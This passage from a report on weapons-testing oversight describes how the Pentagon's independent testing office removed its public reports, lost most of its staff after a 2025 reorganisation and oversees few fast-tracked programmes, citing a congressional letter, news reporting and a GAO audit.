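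These documents describe methods but give no error rates for particular recognition systems. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the conditions in which a system fails would help an enemy deceive it. But the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing had removed even its unclassified annual reports from its website, all of them, by July 31, 2026, according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In the letter, two Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon to restore the reports.

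The office also has fewer staff. After a reorganisation in May 2025, its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programmes per post, up from about two. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

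Fast-tracked weapons receive the least oversight. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The armed services can still test the others themselves, but without the office's independent review.
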